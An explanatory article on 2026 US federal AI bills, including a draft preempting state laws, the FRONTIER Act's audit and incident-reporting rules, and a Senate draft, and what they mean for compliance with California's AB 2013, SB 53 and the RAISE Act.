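In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Your AI Reference (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that a document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013, California's training data law, among the laws the draft would override.

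In exchange, the public would have received federal audits of the largest developers, but these would not have replaced what AB 2013 provides. An audit of catastrophic risk does not help an illustrator find out where a model's training images came from. AB 2013 also applies to small developers, which the audits would not have covered.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the plan over seven weeks and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed the override of state laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation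 per day, far more than SB 53 allows. The bill would also require an annual report on whether the auditors are independent of the industry, a reasonable precaution if developers choose and pay them.

Senators have been working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in September. The bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, allow the government to block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered disclosure of training data or prompts.

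None of these proposals has become law. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current session of Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Members of the next Congress want stricter rules, but a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026). A developer planning for 2027 should therefore expect to comply with AB 2013, SB 53 and, from January 1, the RAISE Act.
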